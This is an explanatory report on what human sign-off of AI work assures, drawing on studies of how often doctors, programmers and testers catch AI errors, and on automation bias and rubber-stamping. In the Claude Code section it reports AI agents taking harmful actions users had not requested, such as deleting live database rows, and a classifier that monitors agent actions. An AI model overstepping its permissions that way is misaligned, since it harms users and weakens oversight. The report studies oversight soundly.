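# What human sign-off on AI outputs assures

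## What does it mean for a person to sign off on AI work?

A sign-off, or approval, is a person's recorded decision to allow a piece of work to be used or released. Engineers, editors and accountants were signing off on work long before artificial intelligence (AI). Organisations, courts and lawmakers now ask for sign-offs on work that AI has produced, usually from a named approver, meaning an identifiable person who puts their name to the approval and can be called on to answer for it. They hope a human check will catch the AI's mistakes, and they want someone to answer for those it misses. Naming an approver partly settles who is accountable. Whether it also makes the work more accurate is an empirical question, but people who write these requirements often assume that it does.

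The hospital group BJC HealthCare and the medical school of Washington University in St. Louis use a typical pipeline for answering patients' messages. Their patients send more than five million messages a year through an online portal. A tool from Epic, which supplies the hospitals' electronic medical record, reads an incoming message, looks up the relevant parts of the patient's record and drafts a reply. A physician or another member of the care team reviews the draft, edits it or discards it before a reply goes out. One of the directors in charge told WashU that there is no automation without clinician approval.

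Steps like this are now common in several lines of work. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 19% of US physicians reported using AI to draft replies to patients' portal messages, up from 9% in 2024. *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) reports that from the start of 2027, a US federal appeals court in Denver will require lawyers and people representing themselves to certify that a human has verified every authority and quotation they cite. In software, the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* guidance bars AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line to a contribution and makes the human submitter responsible for reviewing all AI-generated code. In audits, a partner signs the opinion on a company's accounts and is responsible for the work behind it, including any testing that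 software carried out. Ordinary users now give approval too, because AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps, stop to ask them for permission. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how this blurs the line between using a system and overseeing it.

### Four things a sign-off may provide

A person's sign-off on AI work can bring four benefits, any of which can occur without the others, though people tend to speak of them as one. The released work may contain fewer errors. A particular person may have to answer for the work if it turns out wrong. Knowing this, that person may take more care. The organisation also gets a record, with a name and a date, to show a court or a regulator.

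Academic papers can contain errors even after named authors have signed them and peer reviewers have approved them. According to figures cited in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and USENIX Security, a computer-security conference, contained at least two references that an AI system had probably invented. A few minutes with a search engine would have revealed these errors. We can't tell from this figure how good the checking was, because nobody knows how many invented references the authors and reviewers had already removed.

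The Linux sign-off line is a purer example of sign-off that names someone accountable for the work. By adding it, a contributor certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. A contributor can truthfully certify this about code that crashes. The guidance lists the duty to review separately, and the line is not evidence that anyone reviewed the code. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces the policy to a 2025 meeting of the kernel's maintainers, who treated human accountability for contributions as non-negotiable. The developer who offered to write the policy down did not commit to enforcing it.

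A check can also reduce errors without making anyone accountable for those that remain. An automated test that blocks faulty code does this, and so does an anonymous second reader.

Records are the easiest of the four to produce, so they deserve the most suspicion. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) notes that a declaration that human oversight exists does not prove that any took place. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, separates ceremonial review, which is a formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and the reasoning. Ceremonial review is commonly called rubber-stamping, which means approving something without the examination that others take the approval to represent. A rubber stamp and a careful approval can leave identical entries in the log. A record would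 be more useful if it held more than a signature, and *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, recommends writing down who justifies an assessment, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action.

Even having a named person answer for the work may assure less than the sign-off suggests. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the reviewer as a control who can stop or override the system, and argues that the organisation remains accountable under data-protection law no matter who clicked "approve". On that view, naming a reviewer adds someone to blame but doesn't relieve anyone else of a duty.

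### How much wrong work gets through

Three rates describe how an approver handles AI outputs. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the approver sends back or corrects. The false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that the approver sends back or changes for the worse. The approval rate is the share of all outputs that the approver lets through.

Write e for the share of outputs that are wrong before review, d for the catch rate and r for the share of correct outputs that the approver sends back. Of all outputs, a fraction e(1 − d) is wrong and approved anyway, while a fraction (1 − e)(1 − r) is correct and approved. The share of approved work that is wrong is therefore

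e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − r)]

If 60 of 1,000 outputs are wrong (a 6% error rate) and an approver sends back 1% of the 940 right ones, or about nine, the results depend on the catch rate as follows.

| Catch rate | Wrong outputs caught | Wrong outputs approved | Approval rate | Share of approved work that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 60 | 100% | 6.0% |
| One in seven | 9 | 51 | 98.2% | 5.2% |
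| One in three | 20 | 40 | 97.1% | 4.1% |
| Nine in ten | 54 | 6 | 93.7% | 0.6% |

An approver who catches one error in seven barely changes the product, and about half of what they send back was fine. By the same algebra, review lowers the share of wrong work only if d is larger than r, meaning the approver sends back wrong outputs at a higher rate than right ones. Someone who rejects outputs by coin flip leaves the error share at 6%.

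Organisations often quote the approval rate because they can read it from the system's logs, but it is no substitute for the catch rate. A perfect approver would pass 94% of these 1,000 outputs. An approver who rejected 6% at random would also pass 94%, but about 56 of the roughly 940 approved outputs would be wrong. Figures on how much of a draft people keep have the same weakness. WashU reports that clinicians retain 85% of the content of visit notes drafted by Abridge, a tool that listens to the consultation, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the retained text was right.

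The formula assumes that rejected work is not released, but in many pipelines the approver fixes the draft and sends it. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in real-world pilots clinicians used few of the AI drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending. Suppose that every correction of a wrong draft succeeds, and that r now stands for the share of good drafts that the approver spoils. The share of released work that is wrong becomes e(1 − d) + (1 − e)r. With r still at 1%, a catch rate of one in three leaves 4.9% wrong, and a catch rate of one in seven leaves 6.1%, slightly worse than having no approver. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that human oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies and biases.

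When a system passes only some of its outputs to a person, what sign-off assures also depends on which outputs that person sees. An approver who sees only half of the errors, and catches two thirds of those, catches one third of all errors. *Beyond accuracy* uses a small experiment, with one model and one classification task, to illustrate how much this routing can matter, but it does not test what reviewers did with the outputs they received.

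### What the name adds

Naming the reviewer has a separate effect from the review itself, which is the difference in d between a named reviewer and an unnamed one doing the same job. If an unnamed reviewer would catch one error in seven and a named one would catch one in three, then in the example above the review lowers the share of wrong work from 6.0% to 5.2%, and naming the reviewer lowers it further to 4.1%. If both would catch one in seven, naming the reviewer doesn't improve accuracy, though the organisation does know whom to ask. Naming could also change r. A nervous approver who starts sending back 5% of the good outputs instead of 1% returns 47 of them rather than nine, and the extra rework costs money.

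This difference is hard to see from outside because organisations tend to introduce the check and the name on the same day. The name then gets credit in a before-and-after comparison for whatever the check achieved. In courts, lawyers were signing their filings, under rules that exposed them to sanctions, before any certification about AI was required. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* now requires everyone who helped to draft a filing to sign a certificate on the use of AI, and to certify that a human has personally reviewed any AI-drafted language for accuracy. The order therefore adds a specific statement and the signatures of any drafters who would not otherwise have signed.

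The error rate e also changes. According to Henderson, the data consultant Damien Charlotin found that court cases involving invented citations fell worldwide during 2026 and attributes the fall to greater awareness and better models. This decline came before the Denver court's rule took effect. If that court receives fewer bad filings in 2027, the rule may be part of the reason, but counting them will not show how much it contributed.

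### What an approver needs

To catch errors, an approver needs competence, evidence, time, the authority to refuse and a reason to care. Gaube and colleagues similarly list overseers' knowledge, skills and motivation, along with the time and resources their organisation allows them.

Reviewers need the right expertise for the kind of error they are checking for. A radiologist can tell that an AI-written report has misread a scan, while a developer can more easily spot a slow decline in the model's accuracy across thousands of scans. Reviewers also need evidence to check the output against. *LAAF* lists citations to the retrieved sources, information about uncertainty, and clear criteria, and it warns that review becomes a formality when reviewers are overloaded or the text is fluent enough. It also acknowledges that most independent evaluation of such mechanisms was done under simulated conditions.

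The business case for AI depends partly on saving time, but careful review takes time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of a reviewer who handles three hundred proposals a day, which allows 96 seconds for each over eight hours without a break. At Memorial Hermann (2026), a Texas hospital system, clinicians who start from an AI draft when they comment on test results save an average of nine seconds per comment. Checking the patient's chart once could take that long.

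An approver's authority depends both on the formal right to refuse or replace the output and on what happens to people who use that right. If a manager complains each time an approver's refusal delays a launch, the approver has less authority than the procedure states. Gaube and colleagues single out the worst arrangement, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it.

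Attaching a name to an approval can give the approver a reason to care, but by itself it doesn't give them more competence, evidence, time or authority. So a name should help most with errors the approver could have caught but didn't bother to, and least with errors they couldn't have seen.

### Automation bias

People who could catch an error often fail to when a machine is involved. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. It causes omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a clinician might approve an AI-drafted reply without noticing that it ignores one of the patient's symptoms. It also causes commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine without verifying it or despite contradictory information, such as when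 a clinician sends a draft recommending a drug that the patient's chart rules out.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Skitka measured both. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

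Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions, even with correct gauges in front of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six. On average they guessed that the aid was about 82% reliable, when it was 94% reliable, so they were not following it out of blind faith. Over all 100 events, however, the aided group did better, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68.

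So the aid improved performance overall but worsened it on the events where the aid failed, which are the cases an organisation employs an approver to catch. The error rates should not be applied to office work, because the students had ten seconds to react to a gauge while also handling a joystick, and an approver reading a draft at a desk may well do better. Skitka also found, more relevantly to named approval, that students who felt the aid let them off-load responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds. That is a correlation from a questionnaire filled in after the flights, and students who had relied on the aid may simply have been describing what they did.

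## How many AI errors do human approvers catch?

Approvers usually miss more errors than they catch. In recent studies that gave people AI output containing errors, reviewers caught between about one error in seven and two in five. People checking dictated hospital notes removed about 95% of the serious errors, but professional transcriptionists removed most of those before any doctor signed.

To measure a catch rate, researchers have to know how many errors there were, which ordinary work logs don't show. Some researchers therefore plant errors in the work and see whether the approver finds them. Others have someone recheck the work against a better source, such as the original recording.

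### One dangerous command per tester

The largest test comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Claude Code used to ask permission by default before running a command or changing a file. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom Anthropic hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it.

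Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier, an AI model that reads each action the agent proposes and decides whether to block it. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The company's figures for where the two disagreed are enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
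| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Stopping every command that either the testers or the classifier rejected would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so this compares different people rather than following the same person over time. A drop of this size still fits with people no longer reading prompts after approving dozens of them.

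Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published these results to explain why it was replacing permission prompts with the classifier. The testers were also not working on their own code, and a developer whose customer database is at risk might read more carefully. Each person saw only one planted command, so the study can't show whether a few vigilant people would catch nearly all of them or everyone would catch one occasionally.

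The largest gap is that Anthropic gives no false rejection rate for the testers. People who refused 13.6% of all prompts at random would have scored the same. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* does give a false rejection rate for an earlier version of the classifier, which blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions. That version also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted.

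Those 52 actions give context for the testers' six extra catches. They came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so people had caught at least some of them. The classifier let about nine of the 52 through. People working on their own projects know what they asked for, whereas in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. In the same post, Anthropic acknowledges that handing approval to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

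### What users approve in practice

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company takes this as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex, although it accepts that most of the prompts are probably for safe commands. An approval rate alone can't show whether people are checking what they approve, so finding out would take an experiment.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval before starting work, so people using the same product do say no fairly often when they have an opinion about the question. This isn't a catch rate either, because a user can reject a sound plan after changing their mind about what they want.

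Approvers catch none of the errors in commands that run without a prompt, however carefully they review the others. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain commands run this way, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those that used the classifier. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose which mode to work in and an AI model graded the harm.

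### Doctors and AI-drafted messages

Doctors did somewhat better in a simulation by Biro and colleagues, *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). Twenty primary care doctors in the Baltimore-Washington area each handled 18 patient messages that came with an AI-drafted reply, which they could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained significant errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them:

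- a misspelled drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the average doctor caught about one in three of the wrong AI drafts. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each of the four errors, and only five caught the one involving a child's ketoacidosis. One doctor corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use.

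Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each wrong draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited each wrong draft without correcting the error, perhaps to soften the tone or add a greeting. A hospital that counted edits as proof of review would have recorded these edited drafts as checked.

The estimate is rough because the study tested only twenty doctors on four errors, and the patients were fictitious. The study also had no comparison group answering the same messages without drafts, so we don't know how many doctors would have recognised the ketoacidosis unaided. The simulation may also overstate how many wrong drafts reach real patients, because doctors often don't use the drafts. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, report that clinicians used only 12% to 20% of the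 drafts in several hospital pilots.

### Doctors and wrong diagnostic advice

A randomised trial can show how wrong AI advice affects doctors' performance by comparing doctors who receive it with doctors who receive only sound advice. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran one with 44 doctors in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

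Doctors given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given some wrong ones. Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in, and gave credit for evidence and next steps as well as the diagnosis. On the first-choice diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%. After statistical adjustment, the gaps were 14.0 percentage points for diagnostic reasoning and 18.3 for the first-choice diagnosis, and both are unlikely to be due to chance.

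Both scores are averages over six cases, only three of which had errors, so they understate the effect of the errors and don't measure how many the doctors caught. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the doctors who received wrong advice chose the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the affected cases. Some of these doctors never looked at the advice. The journal digest NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so a doctor who got an affected case right may have spotted the error or never seen it.

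In the trial, 20 hours of training was not enough to protect doctors from wrong advice. Every participant had taken the training, so the trial can't show whether it helped. A further trial with 72 AI-trained doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether prompting doctors to be careful makes a difference.

### Work that looks finished

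AI errors often occur in work that is mostly right. For example, AI-written code may pass its tests but handle one situation wrongly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short tasks each to complete with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed an automated check in another two. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, an error that the check did not detect. The researchers had told the programmers that the check covered only basic functions.

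The programmers fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 65 of the 71 tasks they did some checking beyond the required automated check, but in 23 of those the checking was generic, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to review its own work. In one task, the code was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the example might not have exposed this defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should then be zero.

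In 35 tasks, the programmers ran a relevant test or otherwise produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. In five of those tasks, they looked at the evidence but didn't realise what it meant. Programmers' confidence didn't show whether they had caught a defect. They rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five for 34 of the 43 silent defects that got through.

Reviewers also miss errors in long written answers. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) collected more than 500 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Reviewers, some of whom were medical professionals, judged each answer as a whole and then section by section. Medical experts or fact-checkers later ruled on the disputed sections. Measured against those rulings, a single reviewer caught about 21% of the errors, while an AI model checking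 the same answers caught 71% to 80%, depending on who gave the rulings. The model's score benefits from its own findings having helped decide which sections were in dispute.

The true catch rate could be lower or higher than 21%. The experts and fact-checkers mostly saw sections on which reviewers had disagreed with each other or with the AI model, so an error that everyone overlooked would not count, and the real rate could be lower. But they also sometimes counted missing information as an error, which reviewers had not been asked to look for, and the experts and fact-checkers often disagreed among themselves. When reviewers did flag something, they were usually right, with medical experts upholding 87% of the flags and fact-checkers 75%.

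Raters missed many errors when they judged an answer as a whole. Most of the longer answers that got the highest possible accuracy rating contained at least one wrong section. A sign-off is usually also a single judgement about a whole document.

People also miss errors that nobody planted. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology firm supervised an AI agent that browses the web. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. The person and the agent together got it wrong in ten of the 12 completed attempts, even though all the participants were familiar with such agents and could watch each step on screen. This is not a catch rate, because it leaves out any errors that people corrected along the way.

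### Dictated notes, where review worked

Evidence that human review can remove most errors comes from medical dictation. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI tools that listen to consultations and write the notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But those figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which covered 217 notes that doctors at two US health organisations had dictated in 2016, years before language models were drafting notes.

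Speech recognition software turned each doctor's dictation into a note, which a professional transcriptionist edited and the doctor then reviewed and signed. To find errors, the researchers transcribed each recording themselves, replaying the audio at different speeds, and compared every version of the note with their transcript. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone read the note and so affect the patient's care, including indirectly through billing or a lawsuit. In one example, the software changed "the patient disagreed with this recommendation" into a statement that the patient agreed.

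| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors in all notes |
|---|---|---|
| Software transcript | 138 of 217 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 of 217 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the doctor signed | 17 of 217 (7.8%) | 21 |

The percentages O'Kane and colleagues quote are shares of notes with at least one such error. Transcriptionists cut the total number of errors from 468 to 41, a fall of 91%, and the doctors' review and signature then cut it to 21, a further fall of 49%. The doctors had the harder job, because a trained editor had already missed the errors left for them.

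This matters to hospitals where doctors edit their own transcripts without a transcriptionist. If doctors removed 49% of the original 468 errors, about 240 would remain, which is more than one per note. They might remove a larger share because some of the original errors are easier to catch, or a smaller share because there are so many more to correct. Zhou and colleagues warn that errors may increase if doctors take over the editing without enough time for it.

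Some signed notes clearly received little or no review. When transcriptionists can't make out a word, they leave a conspicuous blank of question marks and underscores for the doctor to fill in. Sixteen signed notes still contained these blanks, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant.

A mistranscribed word is also a different kind of error from those an AI model makes when it composes a note, because the model has to select what to include. O'Kane and colleagues cite an estimate that AI tools invented content in 1.47% of the sentences they wrote and left out clinically relevant content from 3.45% of the sentences in the transcript. They suggest that omissions may be especially hard for a reviewer to notice, since there is nothing on the page to correct. In one of the dictated notes, for example, a doctor prescribed the opioid oxycodone "as needed" for pain, the software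 dropped the words "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put them back.

### What separates high catch rates from low ones

The catch rates below come from different kinds of work, so their order is only a rough guide to what helps.

| Study | Reviewers | What they had to catch | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One dangerous command each | 14% |
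| Cecil and Freedman | Single reviewers of mixed background | Factual errors in medical answers | 21% |
| Biro and colleagues | 20 primary care doctors | Four wrong drafts among 18 | About 33% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | Code defects that passed an automated check | 39% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Doctors signing notes | Errors left by transcriptionists | 49% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Transcriptionists | Errors made by speech recognition | 91% |

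The transcriptionists at the bottom of the table could compare the text with a recording of what the doctor had said. Few approvers of AI work have anything so definite to check against. A doctor reading a drafted reply can open the patient's chart, but the chart doesn't contain the correct reply. Telling reviewers to look for a source doesn't solve this problem. Cecil and Freedman asked the students and AI researchers among their reviewers to find at least one source to guide their judgements. Both groups still caught only a small share of the errors, as did the medical professionals, who had no such instruction.

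**Expertise.** Among the programmers, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediates 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Expertise also helped radiologists, but even the most experienced misread more than half of the mammograms when given wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers rated 19.8% of the mammograms correctly, moderately experienced readers 24.8% and very experienced readers 45.5%. With correct suggestions, all three groups scored around 80%.

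**Visible errors.** Programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study readily noticed defects that made the automated check fail, and they could not hand in the task until it passed. The software detected these errors, so the programmers only had to repair them. When the check passed, some took that as proof that the code was correct. Approvers can also let through errors that anyone who looked would see, such as the unfilled blanks in the signed notes.

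There is less evidence on whether extra time helps approvers catch errors. Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent looking. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial had more than 12 minutes per case, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. Making the search quicker may not help either. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new interface for checking an AI agent's answers. Its 12 users found errors faster, but their decisions were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

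### Why no single figure carries over

These rates may not apply to an organisation's own approval step, partly because errors were unusually common in most of the tests. A fifth of the drafts in Biro and colleagues' simulation were wrong, one group in the diagnosis trial received wrong advice in half its cases, and four of each programmer's six tasks began with faulty code. By comparison, in one study in the review by Hu and colleagues, about 7% of AI drafts in cancer care were judged to pose a risk of severe harm or death. Anthropic's testers met just one dangerous command in a session and had the lowest catch rate in the table. That may be because people look less hard for rare errors, but those testers also differed from the other reviewers in many other ways.

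Participants' awareness that they were in a study could also raise or lower the catch rate. They may have checked more carefully because they thought a researcher was watching, or less carefully because no patient or customer would suffer from a mistake. One programmer told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks felt low-stakes and that serious work would have got more checking.

The catch rate can vary widely even for the same people on the same afternoon. The programmers fixed 28% of the silent defects in their first three tasks. After the researchers showed them how their solutions had done, they fixed 51% in the next three, though some of that gain may be practice. The particular defect mattered even more. Programmers fixed 75% of the silent defects in the task about charges and refunds, but only 8% in the hardest task. In the earlier example of 60 wrong outputs in 1,000, approvers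 would let 15 through at a 75% catch rate and 55 at 8%.

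## Why do approvals become rubber stamps?

Approvals become rubber stamps when approvers stop looking for errors, often because it no longer seems worth the effort: the AI is usually right, objecting takes longer than agreeing, or the queue is too long to read. In some documented cases, the people signing had no realistic chance to look. But a low catch rate doesn't prove rubber-stamping, because some errors are hard to see even when an approver looks for them.

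### Relying on an aid that is usually right

In Skitka's flight simulation, the automated aid failed on only 12 of the 100 events, so it could raise students' overall scores despite the errors it caused.

| Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 | +11.2 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 | −2.3 |
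| 6 with a wrong instruction from the aid | 2.1 | 6.0 | −3.9 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 | +5.0 |

The figures for the 12 failures come from subtracting Skitka's averages from one another. They slightly overstate how often people noticed a failure, because Skitka counted any response to an unannounced event, even a wrong one, as noticing it.

With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses on the events where it worked and about six fewer on the events where it failed. On average, each failure lost roughly four times as many correct responses as each success added. At those rates, the aid would have lowered the total score if it had failed on more than about one event in five, though students would presumably have trusted such a poor aid less.

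A student who obeyed the aid without checking the gauges or the map would have scored 88, which is better than the average without the aid and less than one point below the average with it. The aided students got between five and six of the 12 failures right, but they lost most of that gain by getting about five of the other 88 events wrong, perhaps because they responded too slowly.

A person whose employer judges them on total output has little reason to check a good aid, even though an approver can only help in the 12 cases where the aid fails.

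Students with the aid rated the task just as difficult as the other students did and reported just as much effort. They were no better at following the target with the joystick, so the aid hadn't freed up attention for that.

More recent AI advice can influence people in a similar way. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) reports that people choosing between job applicants showed little bias on their own but followed severely biased recommendations around 90% of the time. The researchers simulated the AI and used AI-written résumés so they could control how biased the advice was. The result doesn't show whether participants had stopped reading the résumés or had read them and found the recommendations persuasive.

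Requiring people to stop and approve an AI's output doesn't necessarily make them want to check it. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026), 63 people spent about 15 minutes using a tool that drafts scientific literature reviews and waits for the user's approval at several stages. When asked afterwards how much they trusted the AI's summaries without additional human checking, 35% gave a high rating. People who gave higher ratings also tended to expect the tool to save them more time, although the correlation was weak (0.30). These ratings are self-reported, and some people who trusted the summaries may still have checked them.

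### When errors are rare

People searching for something miss a larger share of the targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a simplified version of screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

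One cause is that people learn to give up searching sooner when almost every picture has no target, because a quick "no" is then almost always correct. They also come to need stronger evidence before they say "yes", so they may look straight at a target and dismiss it.

Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), added test mammograms to the normal workload of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the test images. Radiologists missed 12% when they read the same images in a batch where half of the cases had cancer.

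A better AI makes errors rarer, which can lower the approver's catch rate. Suppose an approver had the same miss rates as the volunteers in the tool search. With a 10% error rate, the AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs, and the approver misses 16. After an upgrade cuts the error rate to 1%, the AI makes ten errors and the approver misses three. Far fewer errors get through, but the approver's catch rate has fallen from 84% to 70%. An organisation that still assumed 84% would expect only one or two errors to get through.

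An upgrade could even make the released work worse if it reduced the AI's errors only slightly and made the approver much less careful. For example, if the AI's error rate fell from 2% to 1.5% while the share of errors the approver caught fell from 80% to 70%, the errors getting through would rise from 4 to 4.5 per 1,000 outputs. More errors get through only if the share the approver misses grows by a larger factor than the AI's error rate shrinks.

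Approvers also get little practice at catching errors when errors are rare. Someone who reviews 60 outputs a day will get a wrong one about every other day if 1% are wrong. At 0.1%, they'll get one about every three weeks, and they may not find out if they miss it.

The miss rates may not carry over to office work. Checking a contract takes much longer than the seconds needed to look for a hammer in a picture, and it involves more than spotting an object. The rarity of dangerous commands could help explain why Anthropic's testers missed most of them, but so could fatigue, since the testers' catch rate fell over long sessions.

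### When objecting takes more work

Approving a draft often takes one click, while rejecting it can mean writing an explanation, finding the right answer and waiting for a new draft. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested whether this extra work discourages people from objecting.

Researchers asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables from the reports, each with a figure for one year and one category of emissions, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Some workers, picked at random, only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the others also had to type in the right one.

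Workers who had to supply the right figure objected less often. They accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones. They judged 68% of the figures correctly, compared with 66% for workers who only had to mark errors (p = 0.028). That difference disappeared after adjusting for the workers' characteristics and the time they took. Beck and colleagues describe the tendency to avoid the extra work as weak.

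The typing requirement therefore lowered both the catch rate and the false rejection rate. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four with a wrong figure and three with a correct one. For overall accuracy not to fall, the false rejection rate must have dropped by at least four percentage points for every three that the catch rate dropped. Perhaps workers stopped raising the objections they were least sure of, many of which were mistaken.

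Whether that is a good trade depends on what happens after an objection. If the approver's correction goes straight into the finished work, a mistaken objection replaces a right figure with a wrong one, so discouraging doubtful objections may help. If an objection only leads to a second check, a mistaken one takes a few minutes, and a hospital would probably prefer more objections.

Workers' attitudes to AI and automation also predicted how well they did, and better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Among the 1,230 workers surveyed about their attitudes a week before the task, those with less favourable views caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that making people more sceptical would improve their reviews.

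Suspicion was also an advantage in the test because more than half of the scored figures were wrong. Suppose that, compared with a trusting worker, a sceptical worker catches ten percentage points more of the errors and wrongly rejects five points more of the correct figures. If 57 of 100 figures are wrong, the sceptic catches about six more errors and wrongly rejects about two more correct figures. If only six are wrong, the sceptic catches less than one extra error and wrongly rejects almost five extra correct figures.

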